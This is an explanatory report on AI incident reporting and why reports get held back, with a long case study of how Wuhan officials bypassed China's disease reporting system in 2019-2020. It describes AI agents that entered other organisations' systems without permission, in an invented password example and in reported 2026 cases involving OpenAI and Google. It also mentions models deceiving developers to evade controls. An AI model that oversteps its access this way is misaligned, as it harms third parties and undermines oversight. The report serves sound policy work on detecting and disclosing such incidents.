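# Designing AI incident reporting systems that resist concealment

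## What AI incident reports are and why they get held back

AI incident reporting means collecting information about events in which artificial intelligence systems cause harm, or nearly do, and passing it to people who can act on it. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and several other industries have well-established incident reporting systems. Legal duties to report AI incidents are new. China adopted one for generative AI services in 2023, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025). The European Union and California have adopted their own, and New York's takes effect in 2027. These duties are narrow and don't cover most AI systems in use around the world.

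Most of the duties fall on the developer, the company that trains and runs the AI system. The developer usually learns of a failure first and holds the evidence, but it may have strong reasons not to disclose it.

### Terms and an example

In the widest sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside its permitted bounds. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Some events are both. For example, if a program leaves its test environment but causes no harm, the event is a near miss, and it is also an incident because the program acted outside its bounds.

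Official definitions are narrower, and they differ on near misses. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserved "incident" for actual harm and put near misses under "hazards". The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers help build, also accepts "near harm". Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared the laws in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents", which mostly means harm that has already happened. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also covers one kind of event that need not have hurt anyone, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

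An invented example shows how a report reaches a regulator. A developer is testing an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks by itself, on what should be a closed network. On Monday morning an engineer reads the weekend's logs and sees that the agent found a password in an old file and used it to open another company's server. It seems to have copied nothing. She tells her manager, who has a release planned for Friday and asks her to make sure the access was real. She confirms it on Wednesday. The manager tells the legal department, where a lawyer spends a week deciding whether the law applies. The communications office then shortens the draft to two paragraphs and changes "broke into" to "interacted with", and the regulator receives it on the fourteenth day.

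Suppose the law in this country requires organisations to report any unauthorised access to another organisation's computers within 15 days of discovery. Unauthorised access is then the trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. The reporting clock is the deadline and the moment it starts to run. Here that moment is debatable, because "discovery" could mean Monday, Wednesday or the day the lawyer made up his mind. The manager, the lawyer and the communications office were all gatekeepers, people or offices that can stop, delay or rewrite a report before it reaches those who could act on it. Everyone met the deadline, but the regulator still got the news late and in softened form. If the manager had decided on Wednesday that "copied nothing" meant "nothing to report", the regulator would probably never have heard about the incident.

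### Six filters between an event and the public record

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six filters. The table lists the filters, with examples of how a report can be lost at each one through ignorance or on purpose.

| Filter | What has to happen | Lost through ignorance | Lost through choice |
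|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone, or some monitor, notices the event | No monitor covered that test | The company decided not to look |
| Attribution | Someone recognises an AI failure | The victim blames a clerk or an ordinary fault | A manager files it as a network problem |
| Recording | A record comes into being and survives | The log left out the relevant steps | Staff keep the matter out of writing |
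| Disclosure | The record reaches someone who reports it | Nobody knows of the duty | A gatekeeper stops the report |
| Capture | The database picks up the report | The only coverage is in a language its editors do not follow | An authority keeps the report confidential |
| Scope | The event fits the database's definition | An editor misreads the case | The reporter words the event so that it falls outside |

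An event must pass all six filters to reach the database, so the losses compound. If each filter let through four in five of the events that reached it, only about a quarter of all events would be recorded (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

The early filters lose many incidents even when nobody acts in bad faith. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) examines the 2026 cases in which AI agents reached outside systems. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 percent of samples in the runs behind two of its reported cases, and Anthropic's first scan of its own records missed one incident out of four. People can't report incidents they don't know about, but a company that would rather not know can set its monitoring coverage low. A failure to detect an incident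 may therefore result from an earlier choice, even if the usual motive for that choice is cost.

The clearest figures on disclosure come from American hospitals. HHS OIG, the inspector general's office of the US health department, reviewed the records of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and later asked hospitals how they had handled the harm it found. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) concluded that about half of the events appeared in no incident reporting or surveillance system. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* (2025) reported that staff had not considered 46 percent of the missing events to be harm, which is mostly a failure of attribution and definition. A companion memorandum, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined the 94 events that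 hospitals had recorded. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to outside authorities, and they reported five. The sample is small, and some of the other ten may have gone unreported because staff didn't know the rules, but the hospitals already had all ten on record. Hospitals can also get better at recording harm. TechTarget, a trade publisher, noted that the inspector general had found 86 percent of events missing from hospital systems in 2012, against 49 percent now.

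A report that gatekeepers approve may still not become public. Under the EU's AI Act, serious incident reports on high-risk systems go to authorities, not the public. Public databases rely mainly on news reports. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 articles a day, and the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* states that the results probably represent only a subset of what happens. In 2026 the monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

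Some AI incidents are more likely to make the news than others. Mengesha and colleagues rate a shocking chatbot reply to an English-speaking user as very likely to enter a database. They rate a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes as very unlikely to enter one if it operates in a country where no journalist takes an interest. An agent that misbehaves inside a developer's own test network is presumably also unlikely to be recorded, because there is no victim to complain.

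### What each holder of bad news stands to lose

The engineer risks her standing and perhaps her job. She may have built the part that failed, or she may become known as the person who held up the release. Health care again provides evidence. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care*, a review of earlier studies, found that nurses feared discipline, demotion, financial penalties, dismissal and legal action for filing an incident report. In one of those studies, 53 percent of nurses had seen coworkers blame them after an error. Engineers at AI companies are usually better paid and find new work more easily, so they may be less afraid to report, but they too risk immediate harm to themselves for the benefit of strangers.

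An incident report brings questions that can delay a release, so a manager with a release date may be tempted to hold it back. Managers are seldom tempted to lie, because it is easier to decide that the team has fixed the bug and there is nothing left to report. Hospitals gave HHS OIG similar reasons for not investigating harm events. They said that staff had immediately found the cause and dealt with it, or that the event was a known complication of treatment.

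A company that reports an AI incident risks lawsuits, fines, and revealing to rivals how its systems work. *Beyond Predictable Paths (2026)*, a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, cites the weak verification of the Biological Weapons Convention as a case where fear of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

Companies report few AI incidents in their filings to US investors. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched 1,901 AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported 33 of them, or 1.7 percent. The filings named the general type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, which tend to cost the company money, but for only 2 percent of harms to society at large, such as disinformation, for which hardly anyone can sue. This fits the idea that companies disclose risks according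 to their own exposure. It does not prove concealment, because securities law requires companies to disclose only what a reasonable investor would consider important, and the filings don't reveal the companies' motives. The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI.

Officials can also have reasons to keep an incident quiet. They may have approved the system or publicly vouched for it, or they may govern a region that depends on the developer for jobs and taxes. An official in that position is one more person who can stop a report from going further. This danger became familiar in Wuhan in 2019–2020, when early cases bypassed the disease reporting network that China had built after the SARS epidemic.

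All these people gain from silence only if it lasts. Their incentive to stay silent therefore depends heavily on the exposure probability, *q*, which is the chance that an incident becomes known even if its holder says nothing. The holder risks almost nothing by staying silent when *q* is close to zero, but may be better off coming forward early when it is high.

### Concealment, honest uncertainty and delay

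A regulator who receives no report cannot tell whether someone is hiding an event, is unsure about it, or is late in reporting it. Concealment means that a person knows or strongly suspects that an event is reportable and withholds it. With honest uncertainty, the person cannot yet say whether the event was real, whether the AI system caused it, or whether the law covers it. Delay means that the person intends to report the event but has not yet done so.

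All of these turn up in a single workplace. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* surveyed 232 nurses about why they had failed to report such exposures. Fear of blame was a strong influence for 45 percent of them, and fear for their appraisal, contract or promotion was for 42 percent. But when the nurses had to name one main reason, 14 percent chose a long or complicated procedure, slightly more than the 12.5 percent who chose fear of blame and the 12.5 percent who chose not knowing how or where to report. A promise not to punish nurses would do little for those who don't know how or where to report.

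Concealment, uncertainty and delay need different remedies. To reduce concealment, a designer can change what the person who knows about an incident stands to lose, or let the information reach others without going through that person. Clear reporting triggers help with uncertainty, as does permission to file a provisional report and correct it later. Shorter forms, enough staff and firm deadlines reduce delay. A remedy applied to the wrong problem can do harm. For example, a heavy penalty for withholding known information gives people a reason to avoid finding out about incidents.

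In the invented example, the engineer spent two days checking out of honest uncertainty. The lawyer took a week, partly from uncertainty and partly to delay, and the softened wording was a mild form of concealment. Telling these motives apart required dated internal records, which outsiders rarely have. When OpenAI stated in 2026 that its review of "petabytes of agent activity logs" would take months, nobody outside the company could judge how much of that time the work needed.

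A long delay in reporting an incident is, by itself, weak evidence that a company concealed it. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a mean reporting delay of 170 days for 75 self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Because that database depends on the press, much of the delay may reflect how long journalists and editors take to pick up a case rather than anything a company did.

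### What the reports are for

A report can warn others in time to prevent more harm, help people learn why the system failed, and help hold someone accountable. Each aim requires a different kind of report. A warning has to go out fast, even when many facts are missing. A report meant for learning has to be detailed and candid, including about mistakes that broke no rule. A report used to hold someone accountable has to include names and proof, and anyone who expects a penalty has reason to wait for certainty and then say as little as possible.

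Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine US industries and concluded that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare, because the two goals lead to opposite design choices. Staff will not voluntarily confide in an agency that might fine them. This reluctance can outlast any punishment. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*, a review of the English health service, describes focus groups in mental health care where many participants believed that incident reports existed mainly to assign blame.

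One answer is to run separate systems. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposed in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that governments combine mandatory reports from organisations with voluntary reports and reports from the public, and have an independent agency investigate the causes. European aviation shows that mandatory reporting can coexist with protection for reporters. Its rules require people to report incidents, but also protect them from punishment and remove names from the record. Those protections are for individuals, and it is harder to decide whether companies should get the same leniency.

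Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone learns from them. HHS OIG had enough information to see how hospitals responded to 48 of the harm events they had on file. The hospitals had investigated 17 of the 48 and made changes after 11.

### The comparison with disease surveillance

Public health agencies have long worked with missing and late reports. Mandatory notification laws require doctors and laboratories to report certain diseases. In syndromic surveillance, agencies watch indirect signs, such as symptoms or medicine sales, for unusual patterns before anyone has confirmed a diagnosis. In event-based surveillance, they collect and check unofficial reports, including news, rumours and posts by professionals.

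AI has counterparts to at least two of these. The EU and California rules are a form of notification, and the OECD's monitor, which works from news articles, resembles event-based surveillance. Mengesha and colleagues point out that AI systems, like pathogens, reach populations of unknown size, and that reporting on both is incomplete and uneven. A rise in reports may mean more harm, wider use or only more attention. Epidemiologists have methods for distinguishing between these.

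The comparison with infectious disease is weaker when it comes to who holds the evidence. Patients with an infectious disease go to many hospitals, where doctors with different employers can each notice something odd, and a laboratory elsewhere can test a sample. An AI incident may leave traces only on one company's servers. Lemieux and Abouzeid observe that the organisation running the agent also controls the record, the labels and the timing. That organisation is also reporting on its own product, so it is more like a drug maker reporting a side effect than a hospital reporting an infected patient.

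Some AI incidents leave traces outside the developer's network. In the invented example, the server's owner could have found the login in its own logs. In 2026 the research laboratory Transluce used public material to date the earliest known agent activity to March, whereas earlier accounts had begun in May. But if an agent misbehaves without leaving the developer's network, outsiders have no such traces to find, and the probability of exposure depends almost entirely on people inside the developer.

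## How China's post-SARS reporting system was bypassed in Wuhan

In December 2019, several Wuhan hospitals had records of the first signs of COVID-19, and some of their doctors recognised that something was wrong. China had a working national computer system that could report such cases to Beijing within hours, but the hospitals did not enter them. The head of the national disease control agency learned of the outbreak from documents circulating in chat groups.

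### What went wrong during SARS

SARS, a severe lung disease, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002. It infected more than 8,400 people worldwide and killed 916. At that time, counties reported infectious disease figures to the city, which passed them to the province, which passed them to the health ministry. Monthly figures took 30 to 40 days to arrive in the early decades of this arrangement, according to *Human Rabies in China, 1960-2014*. Some areas got computers from the mid-1980s, but the figures still had to pass through every level.

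The rules also made it easy to stay silent. *Beyond pilotitis*, a study of digital health projects, notes that provincial governments needed the ministry's permission to announce an epidemic. They had no legal duty to report atypical pneumonia, which was the first diagnosis doctors gave to SARS patients.

According to *Public Health Crises In Comparison* (2021), a study of China's response to SARS and COVID-19, outbreak information was a state secret, so Guangdong's health officials could not discuss the disease with other provinces until the Communist Party let the health ministry announce it. Officials told the public on 11 February 2003 that the disease was under "effective control", and the province stopped reporting cases on 23 February. In March, military hospitals in Beijing reportedly had orders to keep quiet about their SARS patients during the annual session of the national legislature.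 The global health scholar Yanzhong Huang writes in *China's Public Health Response to the COVID-19 Outbreak* that the central government took decisive action in April, after a retired doctor, Jiang Yanyong, exposed the cover-up.

### What China built

On 1 January 2004 China opened a national online system for direct reporting, in which a report goes from the point of observation to the top authority without passing through intermediate levels. The Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (China CDC) runs it. A hospital fills in an electronic form for each patient, and health authorities from the county to Beijing can see the record at once. By 2017 the law required hospitals to report 39 diseases, the most dangerous within two hours of diagnosis and the others within 24 hours.

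In 2008 China CDC added automatic alerts, which *Comparing national infectious disease surveillance systems* (Vlieg, Fanoy and colleagues, 2017) describes. For common diseases such as dengue, a program compares a county's cases over the past seven days with those from the previous five years. For rare and severe diseases, a single case triggers an alert. The program then sends a text message to the county's disease control centre, where staff have to check the signal and investigate. *For Whom the Warning System Tolls* (Liu, 2021) adds that more than five cases of unidentified pneumonia in one area should bring investigators from China CDC. All of these steps depend on hospital staff first entering cases into the system.

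State media and health officials described the system as fast and nearly complete in coverage. Xinhua (2014), the state news agency, reported that 68,000 units reported to the system, that 98 percent of hospitals at county level and above did so online in real time, and that decision-makers heard of an epidemic within four hours. A health official quoted in Xinhua's *National health response teams capable of covering all provincial regions of China* (2023) said the average reporting time had fallen from five days to four hours.

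Officials have given different dates for that improvement. China Services Info's *Country's safeguards for health boosted in past decade* places it in 2015, while Global Times' *China shortens infectious disease reporting time to four hours* (2024) places it in the years since 2021. Reporting is also slower in some places. In one district of Chongqing, reports took 10.7 hours on average in the first half of 2023, according to *基于2024年重庆市医防协同信息平台运用的传染病报告时限分析*, a study of 47 reporting institutions. These averages exclude cases that were never reported.

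The system worked fairly well for known diseases. Its alerts picked up all 30 dengue outbreaks in China between 2009 and 2012. Several evaluations from 2005 to 2015 estimated that hospitals failed to report 4 to 23 percent of cases of the listed diseases. A survey of 84 institutions, *中国医疗机构传染病网络直报管理工作现状调查*, found that 12.67 percent of cases went unreported. In November 2019, weeks before the Wuhan outbreak, China CDC warned the public about pneumonic plague in Inner Mongolia after two cases.

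The system also helped in 2013, when a bird flu virus called H7N9 began to infect people. *Use of National Pneumonia Surveillance to Describe Influenza A(H7N9) Virus Epidemiology* (Xiang, Havers and colleagues, 2013) reports that 94 of the first 127 confirmed cases came through the system's channel for unexplained pneumonia. After three cities closed their live-poultry markets, the share of reported patients who tested positive fell from 21 percent to 4 percent in the first week and 2 percent in the second. This made it more likely that cases had dropped because infections had fallen, rather than because doctors were testing fewer people.

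### The channel for pneumonia of unknown cause

In 2004, China set up a separate channel for reporting pneumonia of unknown cause, because a list of known diseases cannot include one that nobody has seen before. Doctors had to report any patient without a clear diagnosis who met four criteria: a fever above 38 °C, signs of pneumonia on an X-ray, a low or normal white blood cell count early in the illness, and no improvement after three to five days of antibiotics.

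Very few doctors used the channel. Between January 2004 and March 2013, it received 1,016 reports from all of China. Another study found 442 patients who met the criteria at just six hospitals in a single year.

*Lessons from an active surveillance pilot* (Xiang, Song and colleagues, 2019) describes the most direct test, which took place in 2016 at two hospitals in Anhui province. Trained officers checked admissions every day for three months. Among 2,619 patients with acute respiratory infections, they found 335 who met the criteria, and the hospitals had reported none of them through the channel.

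A report needed three approvals inside the hospital before anyone could enter it in the national channel. The doctor told a supervisor, the supervisor told the director, and the director decided whether to consult an expert committee, which had the final say. Only one of the 335 cases began this way. The committee passed it on, and the hospital sent samples to the local disease control centre. The influenza tests came back negative, and nobody entered the case in the national channel. The channel existed to catch severe pneumonia that was not influenza, but staff seem to have treated it as a way to report bird flu.

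The doctors said they had not known about the channel in 76 percent of the cases discussed in interviews, and had not understood the criteria in 53 percent. At one of the hospitals, none of the 37 doctors interviewed had heard of the channel. National training had stopped in 2008. Their explanations had little to do with politics and did not include fear of officials, although doctors may not have wanted to mention it in a study led by China CDC.

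Doctors also had little to gain from reporting a patient. They had to collect samples, supply information to committees, cooperate with investigators and move the patient to an isolation ward, and about three-quarters of the patients reported before the H7N9 outbreak never got a specific diagnosis.

Xiang and colleagues estimated that full reporting by doctors would produce hundreds of thousands of cases a year, far more than laboratories could test. During the H7N9 outbreak in 2013, health authorities let reports bypass the expert committees. They received 1,118 reports in five weeks, more than in the previous nine years, and laboratories soon struggled to keep up. The authorities then restored the old procedure, and reporting fell.

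The committees were probably not the only obstacle, because the authorities had also relaxed the antibiotics criterion and the outbreak was in the news. Provinces without H7N9 cases had 57 percent of the population but sent only 10 percent of the reports. Doctors there apparently saw little reason to report cases even when reporting was easier.

By 2019, the part of the system meant for new diseases had received almost no reports for most of its existence, so many of the Wuhan cases might have gone unreported even if no official had interfered.

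### The last days of December 2019

Zhang Jixian, a respiratory doctor in Wuhan, saw three members of one family with similar pneumonia and alerted her hospital on 27 December. The hospital told the district disease control centre, which sent investigators. Over the next two days she saw four more patients, all workers at the Huanan Seafood Market, and raised the alarm again on 29 December. Six of the patients then moved to Jinyintan Hospital, which specialises in infectious diseases.

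Zhang had done what her position allowed. *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021) reports that doctors could not log in to the direct reporting system themselves. Only a designated office in each hospital could, and in late December these offices telephoned the local disease control centres instead of entering the cases. Hospitals had got into the habit of deferring to local health officials about troublesome infections, according to a New York Times investigation that the NZ Herald republished in March 2020. By 30 December the local centres had counted 25 cases.

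That day the Wuhan Health Commission sent hospitals two urgent notices. It told them to email their recent cases by 4 p.m. and forbade anyone to release information about treatment without approval. Somebody leaked the notices online within hours.

Gao Fu, the director of China CDC, saw them in his group chats that evening. He had told an interviewer in March that he was "very confident" that nothing like SARS would happen again. According to the political scientist Dali Yang's article *China's early warning system didn't work on covid-19. Here's the story* (Good Authority, 2020), Gao then telephoned the head of Wuhan's disease control centre, learned that cases were well above the reporting threshold, and alerted the National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry. A team of national experts left for Wuhan the next day.

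The news also reached people abroad. On 30 December ProMED, an email service that health professionals use to share signs of possible outbreaks, posted a request for information about the Wuhan cases. The World Health Organization (WHO) asked China about them on 1 January, and China shared information with it on 3 January.

Two doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital had meanwhile warned their colleagues. Ai Fen, the head of the emergency department, circled the word "SARS" on a patient's laboratory report and sent a picture to other doctors. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, shared the picture with former classmates in a private chat group. Both were reprimanded, and the hospital's party secretary accused Ai of harming Wuhan's stability and development. The police summoned Li on 3 January and had him sign a statement that he had spread false information and disturbed public order. He died of COVID-19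 in February. Police reports mentioned eight people in all, every one a health worker.

In its first public announcement, on 31 December, the city reported 27 cases, described the disease as preventable and controllable, and said there was no clear sign of spread between people. China CDC later counted 104 cases for December, including 15 deaths. That count was retrospective, so the gap between the two figures does not show how much officials knew on 31 December.

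### Narrower criteria and more approvals in January 2020

Hospitals entered some of the first cases in the direct reporting system on 3 January. The same day, an official from a district disease control centre told the doctor in charge of infection reports at Wuhan Central Hospital to wait, saying that this was a special disease and that superiors would decide when to report it.

The Wuhan Health Commission also ruled that a patient counted as a confirmed case only if he or she had been to the seafood market or in close contact with someone who had. A patient with typical symptoms who caught the virus from a stranger on a bus would not count. Lv and colleagues note that the commission had added this condition to the national experts' diagnostic protocol. The condition helped to hide the fact that the virus could spread between people who had nothing to do with the market.

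The commission published no updates from 6 to 10 January, while Wuhan held its "two sessions", the annual meetings of the city's legislature and political advisory body. A second group of national experts arrived on 8 January. The next day, according to a report by the Chinese magazine Caixin that Huang cites, provincial health authorities deleted two cases that Zhongnan Hospital had submitted.

A doctor who attended a meeting at the city's health commission on 10 January later told Liu, under a pseudonym, that local officials had presented 41 confirmed cases and more than 100 suspected ones, and that the visiting experts had wanted to report all of them. The next day, the city announced only the 41 confirmed cases.

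On 12 January the Hubei provincial health commission restricted reporting further, allowing a hospital to report a case of unexplained pneumonia only after city and provincial experts had confirmed it and the commission had approved it. According to Huang, the direct reporting system had already stopped working on 10 January and did not resume until 24 January. The province held its own two sessions in Wuhan from 11 to 17 January, while the city's official case count stayed at 41. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that 1,723 people in Wuhan had developed symptoms by 12 January.

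Infections among health workers were the clearest sign that the disease was spreading between people, because these workers had caught it from patients. Seven health workers had fallen ill by 11 January, but the city's health commission said that day that none were infected. Nobody told the visiting experts about these cases, and they concluded that there was no clear evidence of spread between people.

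Evidence from outside Wuhan was harder to control. On 13 January Thailand identified a case in a woman from Wuhan who had not visited the seafood market. On 17 January Yuen Kwok-yung, a professor in Hong Kong, emailed China CDC about infections in a Shenzhen family, including one in a member who had never been to Wuhan. He then joined a third team of experts, which visited Wuhan's hospitals on 19 January. The doctors there answered from a script. Zhong Nanshan, the team's leader, who was famous for his work on SARS, kept asking and learned that a single patient at Wuhan Union Hospital had infected 14 health workers. On 20 January he said on national television that the virus spread between people, and the government made the disease notifiable the same day.

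### Who could stop a report and what they risked

The system was designed to send a hospital's report to Beijing in a single step. The table lists the people who could delay the report in practice and those who could keep the result from the public. The last column is partly inference, because few of them have explained their actions.

| Gatekeeper | How they could stop the information | What they risked by letting it through |
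|---|---|---|
| Treating doctor | Mention the case to nobody | Extra work, and a reprimand if the news spread |
| Supervisor, director and expert committee | Decide that the case did not meet the criteria | Blame for a false alarm or for embarrassing the hospital |
| Hospital's reporting office | Telephone the district instead of entering the case | A conflict with the local health officials |
| District and city disease control centres | Tell hospitals to wait for instructions | Disobeying the local leaders who decide their careers |
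| Wuhan Health Commission | Narrow the criteria or stop publishing figures | Disturbing the city's political meetings and its holiday trade |
| Hubei health commission | Delete cases or refuse approval | Trouble with provincial leaders during their own meetings |
| Visiting experts | Accept what local officials told them | A quarrel with the people who controlled their access |
| National Health Commission | Put off a public warning | Alarming the country just before the Spring Festival |

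Most of these people would have faced immediate consequences for passing on the news, but none for withholding it unless the outbreak grew. A doctor at a Wuhan fever clinic said in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* that he had never heard of the warning system and would not have bothered with it, since he had nothing to gain by reporting and nobody would have blamed him for not doing so.

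Further up, the chain of command mattered more. Lv and colleagues explain that local health officials in China answer to two sets of superiors. The health authority one level up gives non-binding professional guidance. Local party and government leaders give binding orders and decide on promotions, and these leaders' own careers depend mainly on social stability and economic growth. When the two disagree, health officials usually follow the local leaders.

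### Competing explanations for the delay

Lv and colleagues hold local governments mainly responsible, but they also argue that national law gave those governments the means. China centralised disease reporting after SARS, but a 2007 law put local governments in charge of all health emergencies below the highest of four levels. They could direct disease surveillance and decide when to warn the public. Hospitals and disease control centres therefore had to obey the officials whom the reporting system was supposed to bypass. China CDC could only advise these institutions.

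Hospitals also had only a weak duty to use the online system. An administrative standard required them to enter unknown diseases within two hours, but it was not legally binding, and the regulations set no penalty for failing to use the system. *Status and Challenges of Public Health Emergency Management in China* instead describes a rule that hospitals report serious diseases of unknown cause within two hours by telephone or fax. A hospital that only telephoned the district could therefore claim to have met its duty.

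The notices of 30 December, the criteria, the deleted cases and the order of 12 January are good evidence that local officials interfered. Dali Yang told the New York Times that the local health administration had clearly chosen not to use the system. The officials' motives are less certain. Shao Yiming, a virologist at China CDC, thought Wuhan's leaders expected the outbreak to fade as earlier bursts of bird flu had. If he is right, some of them may have thought they were sparing everyone a needless panic.

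Local officials, including the mayor of Wuhan, replied that they could not disclose more without approval from higher authorities. Their claim had some basis, because the National Health Commission controls the release of information on infectious diseases. After SARS, the health ministry let provinces and cities publish general information about diseases that the law required hospitals to report, but the new disease was not yet among them.

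Central authorities also restricted information. Censors began deleting terms such as "Wuhan Unknown Pneumonia" on 31 December, and on 3 January the National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over their virus samples or destroy them. Xi Jinping later wrote that he had given instructions about the outbreak at a party leadership meeting on 7 January, but their content remains unknown. Huang infers from later events and leaks that Xi wanted the outbreak contained without spoiling the Spring Festival.

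Even so, Huang considers local and provincial officials largely responsible for the early failure. He notes that the party secretaries of Wuhan and Hubei lost their posts in February, but no senior national official did. This is weak evidence, because the central leaders decided whom to punish. His stronger argument is that the central leaders lacked accurate information. When the head of the National Health Commission warned the provinces on 14 January, he still treated human-to-human spread as an open question.

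A less political explanation is that the system suited known diseases but worked poorly for a new one. Several medical specialists took this view in a January 2020 *South China Morning Post* article, "China's post-Sars reporting system may explain long delays in announcing new cases". A Guangdong health official said that announcing a case required a positive local test, a second positive test in Beijing, and a review by an expert panel. Test kits did not reach Hubei until 16 January. Honest caution therefore accounts for some of the delay in confirming cases. But the channel for unexplained pneumonia existed so that hospitals could report before anyone had a test. Yang Gonghuan, a retired official who had helped set up the system, had no doubt that the rules required hospitals to enter the Wuhan cases.

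The official account at first was that reporting had been timely. On 4 February 2020, Hubei announced a merit award for Zhang Jixian because she had got her hospital to report on 29 December. Yang remarked in Good Authority that the award was a reminder that nobody had reported the earlier cases. China CDC was careful to say in its statements that it had "learned of" the outbreak, and its deputy director, Feng Zijian, admitted that the direct reporting system was "not activated that expeditiously". In June 2020, the government published a long account of its response that did not mention the channel for unexplained pneumonia.

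The claim is stronger when 2019 is compared with SARS. National health experts took two months or more to hear about SARS, but in 2019 they heard within days of Zhang's first report. *Public Health Crises In Comparison* treats this as a real improvement and counts Gao's chat groups as part of the communications network that made it possible. Without the leaked notices, the delay would probably have been longer.

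These explanations apply to different weeks. Until about 27 December, the main problem was probably that doctors did not recognise a new disease and hardly ever used the channel for reporting one. From 30 December, local officials knew about the cluster and controlled what went into the system. The National Health Commission also knew from that evening, so it was partly responsible for the lack of a clear public warning over the next three weeks, even if local officials were misleading it. Yang (2026) takes a similar view in *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* and adds that experts as well as officials clung to the theory that people were catching the virus from animals at the market.

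The harm caused by the missing reports is hard to estimate. One model suggested that acting a week earlier in January would have prevented two-thirds of the infections, and another that acting three weeks earlier would have prevented 95 percent. But these are estimates of the effect of earlier action, not of earlier reporting, and Beijing closed off Wuhan on 23 January, more than three weeks after it learned of the outbreak. Entering the first cases promptly might have gained only a few days by itself. An honest count in early January that included the infected health workers would probably have made a bigger difference.

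### Reforms since 2020

China has since widened its disease surveillance. In 2021 it created a national disease control administration with more authority than China CDC. The legislature adopted a revised infectious disease law on 30 April 2025 and a new law on public health emergencies on 12 September 2025, and both took effect that year.

The revised law lets authorities respond to an outbreak of unknown cause with the strictest measures when necessary, so they no longer have to identify the disease first. Both laws prohibit concealing, delaying or interfering with reports. The emergency law also gives immunity to people who report. The city of Beijing had introduced a similar rule in 2020, under which nobody is punished for a false alarm raised without malice.

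Other changes add sources of information. Rules issued at the end of 2025 require hospitals to monitor diseases of unknown cause, groups of symptoms and the number of visits to fever clinics, and to report anything abnormal to the local disease control centre. Disease control authorities must also monitor online drug sales and public discussion. Provinces must run hotlines and online platforms where anyone can report signs of an outbreak, and since February 2026 the first to report a major one can receive a reward. The older system has also kept growing, and covered 84,000 medical institutions by July 2024, according to Wang (2024), in *China expands infectious disease direct reporting system*.

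These reforms make it harder for some gatekeepers to block reports. A doctor whose hospital withholds a report can now call a hotline, and a sudden rise in visits to fever clinics may be noticed even if no one has made a diagnosis. Some hospitals are also connecting their computers to the disease control system. When the Chongqing district did this, average reporting time fell from 10.7 hours to 8.7, and the smallest clinics improved most. Lv and colleagues had recommended such a link, with automatic detection of outbreaks, so that reporting would depend less on the hospital's decision.

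They had also recommended giving professional health authorities binding power over disease reporting and emergency levels. China has done this only in part. The new national administration leads local disease control centres in professional matters, but local leaders have kept authority over their territory. An earlier draft of the revised law, NPC Observer's *中华人民共和国传染病防治法(修订草案)* (2023), placed disease control under the leadership of the Communist Party and stressed local responsibility. Official explanations of the final version describe party leadership as one of its core features. Many of the new signals also go first to local or provincial offices, where an official can still dismiss them.

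Yang therefore expects China to handle the next new disease better than it handled the Wuhan outbreak, but he is least confident about the first days, when the evidence is uncertain and local officials who raise the alarm may still damage their careers. The ban on interference will work only if someone enforces it against those officials' superiors.

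## How the AI incidents of 2026 came to light

In 2026, several AI developers found that their agents had entered other organisations' computers or websites without permission during training and testing. Unlike hospitals in Wuhan, which had an official reporting system but did not use it, AI developers had no comparable system. It is doubtful that any law required them to report the incidents, and in practice each company decided for itself whom to tell and when.

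Four of the cases have enough known dates to compare. In each, the first public statement came from someone outside the developer or followed an outsider's question. The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare case. A dash marks a date missing from the accounts cited below.

| | Hugging Face | German wiki | Medicare portal | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | Google |
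| Event | 11–13 July | 24 May–22 June | 19 June | May |
| Developer first knew | 20 July (warning signs from about 26 May) | About 21 June, judging by visits from OpenAI's network | By 12 August | — |
| Notice to victim or government | 20 July | — | 10 September | — |
| Public disclosure | 16 July by the victim, 21 July by OpenAI | 4 September, confirmed by OpenAI on 5 September | 24 September | Between late July and late September |
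| Who broke the news | Hugging Face | Outside researchers | Australia's prime minister | Google, after a newspaper asked |
| Event to developer's knowledge | 9 days | 28 days | 54 days | — |
| Knowledge to notice | Same day | — | 29 days | — |
| Knowledge to public disclosure | 1 day (by OpenAI) | 75 days | 43 days | — |
| Event to public disclosure | 5 days | 103 days | 97 days | Nearly two months |

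### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

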